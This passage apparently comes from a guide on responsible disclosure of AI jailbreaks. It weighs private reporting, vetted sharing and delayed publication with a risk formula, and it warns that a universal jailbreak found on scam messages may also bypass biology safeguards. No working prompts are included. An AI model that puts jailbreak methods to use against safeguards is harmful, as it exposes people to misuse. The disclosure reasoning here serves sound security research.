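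Even then, the researcher should start with a private report, because it might lead to the same fix at almost no risk. Full publication makes sense only if providers ignore her. Before publishing in full, she could try CERT/CC or a government body, or publish evidence of the failure without the prompts.

The other options reduce different parts of the formula. Sharing prompts only with vetted researchers keeps the prompts from nearly all N attackers. Leaving out the prompts and code reduces a, because fewer readers can use what remains. Waiting for a fix also reduces a, though not necessarily to zero.

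If nobody can fix a flaw soon, K is close to zero, so publishing prevents almost no harm to offset the harm it adds. If s and h are also high, the researcher should withhold the working method but can still warn people that the weakness exists.

A researcher should take particular care with a universal jailbreak, because she may have tested it only on something minor. If a method for getting scam messages also gets past the safeguards on biology, she should use the numbers for biology when deciding whether to publish.
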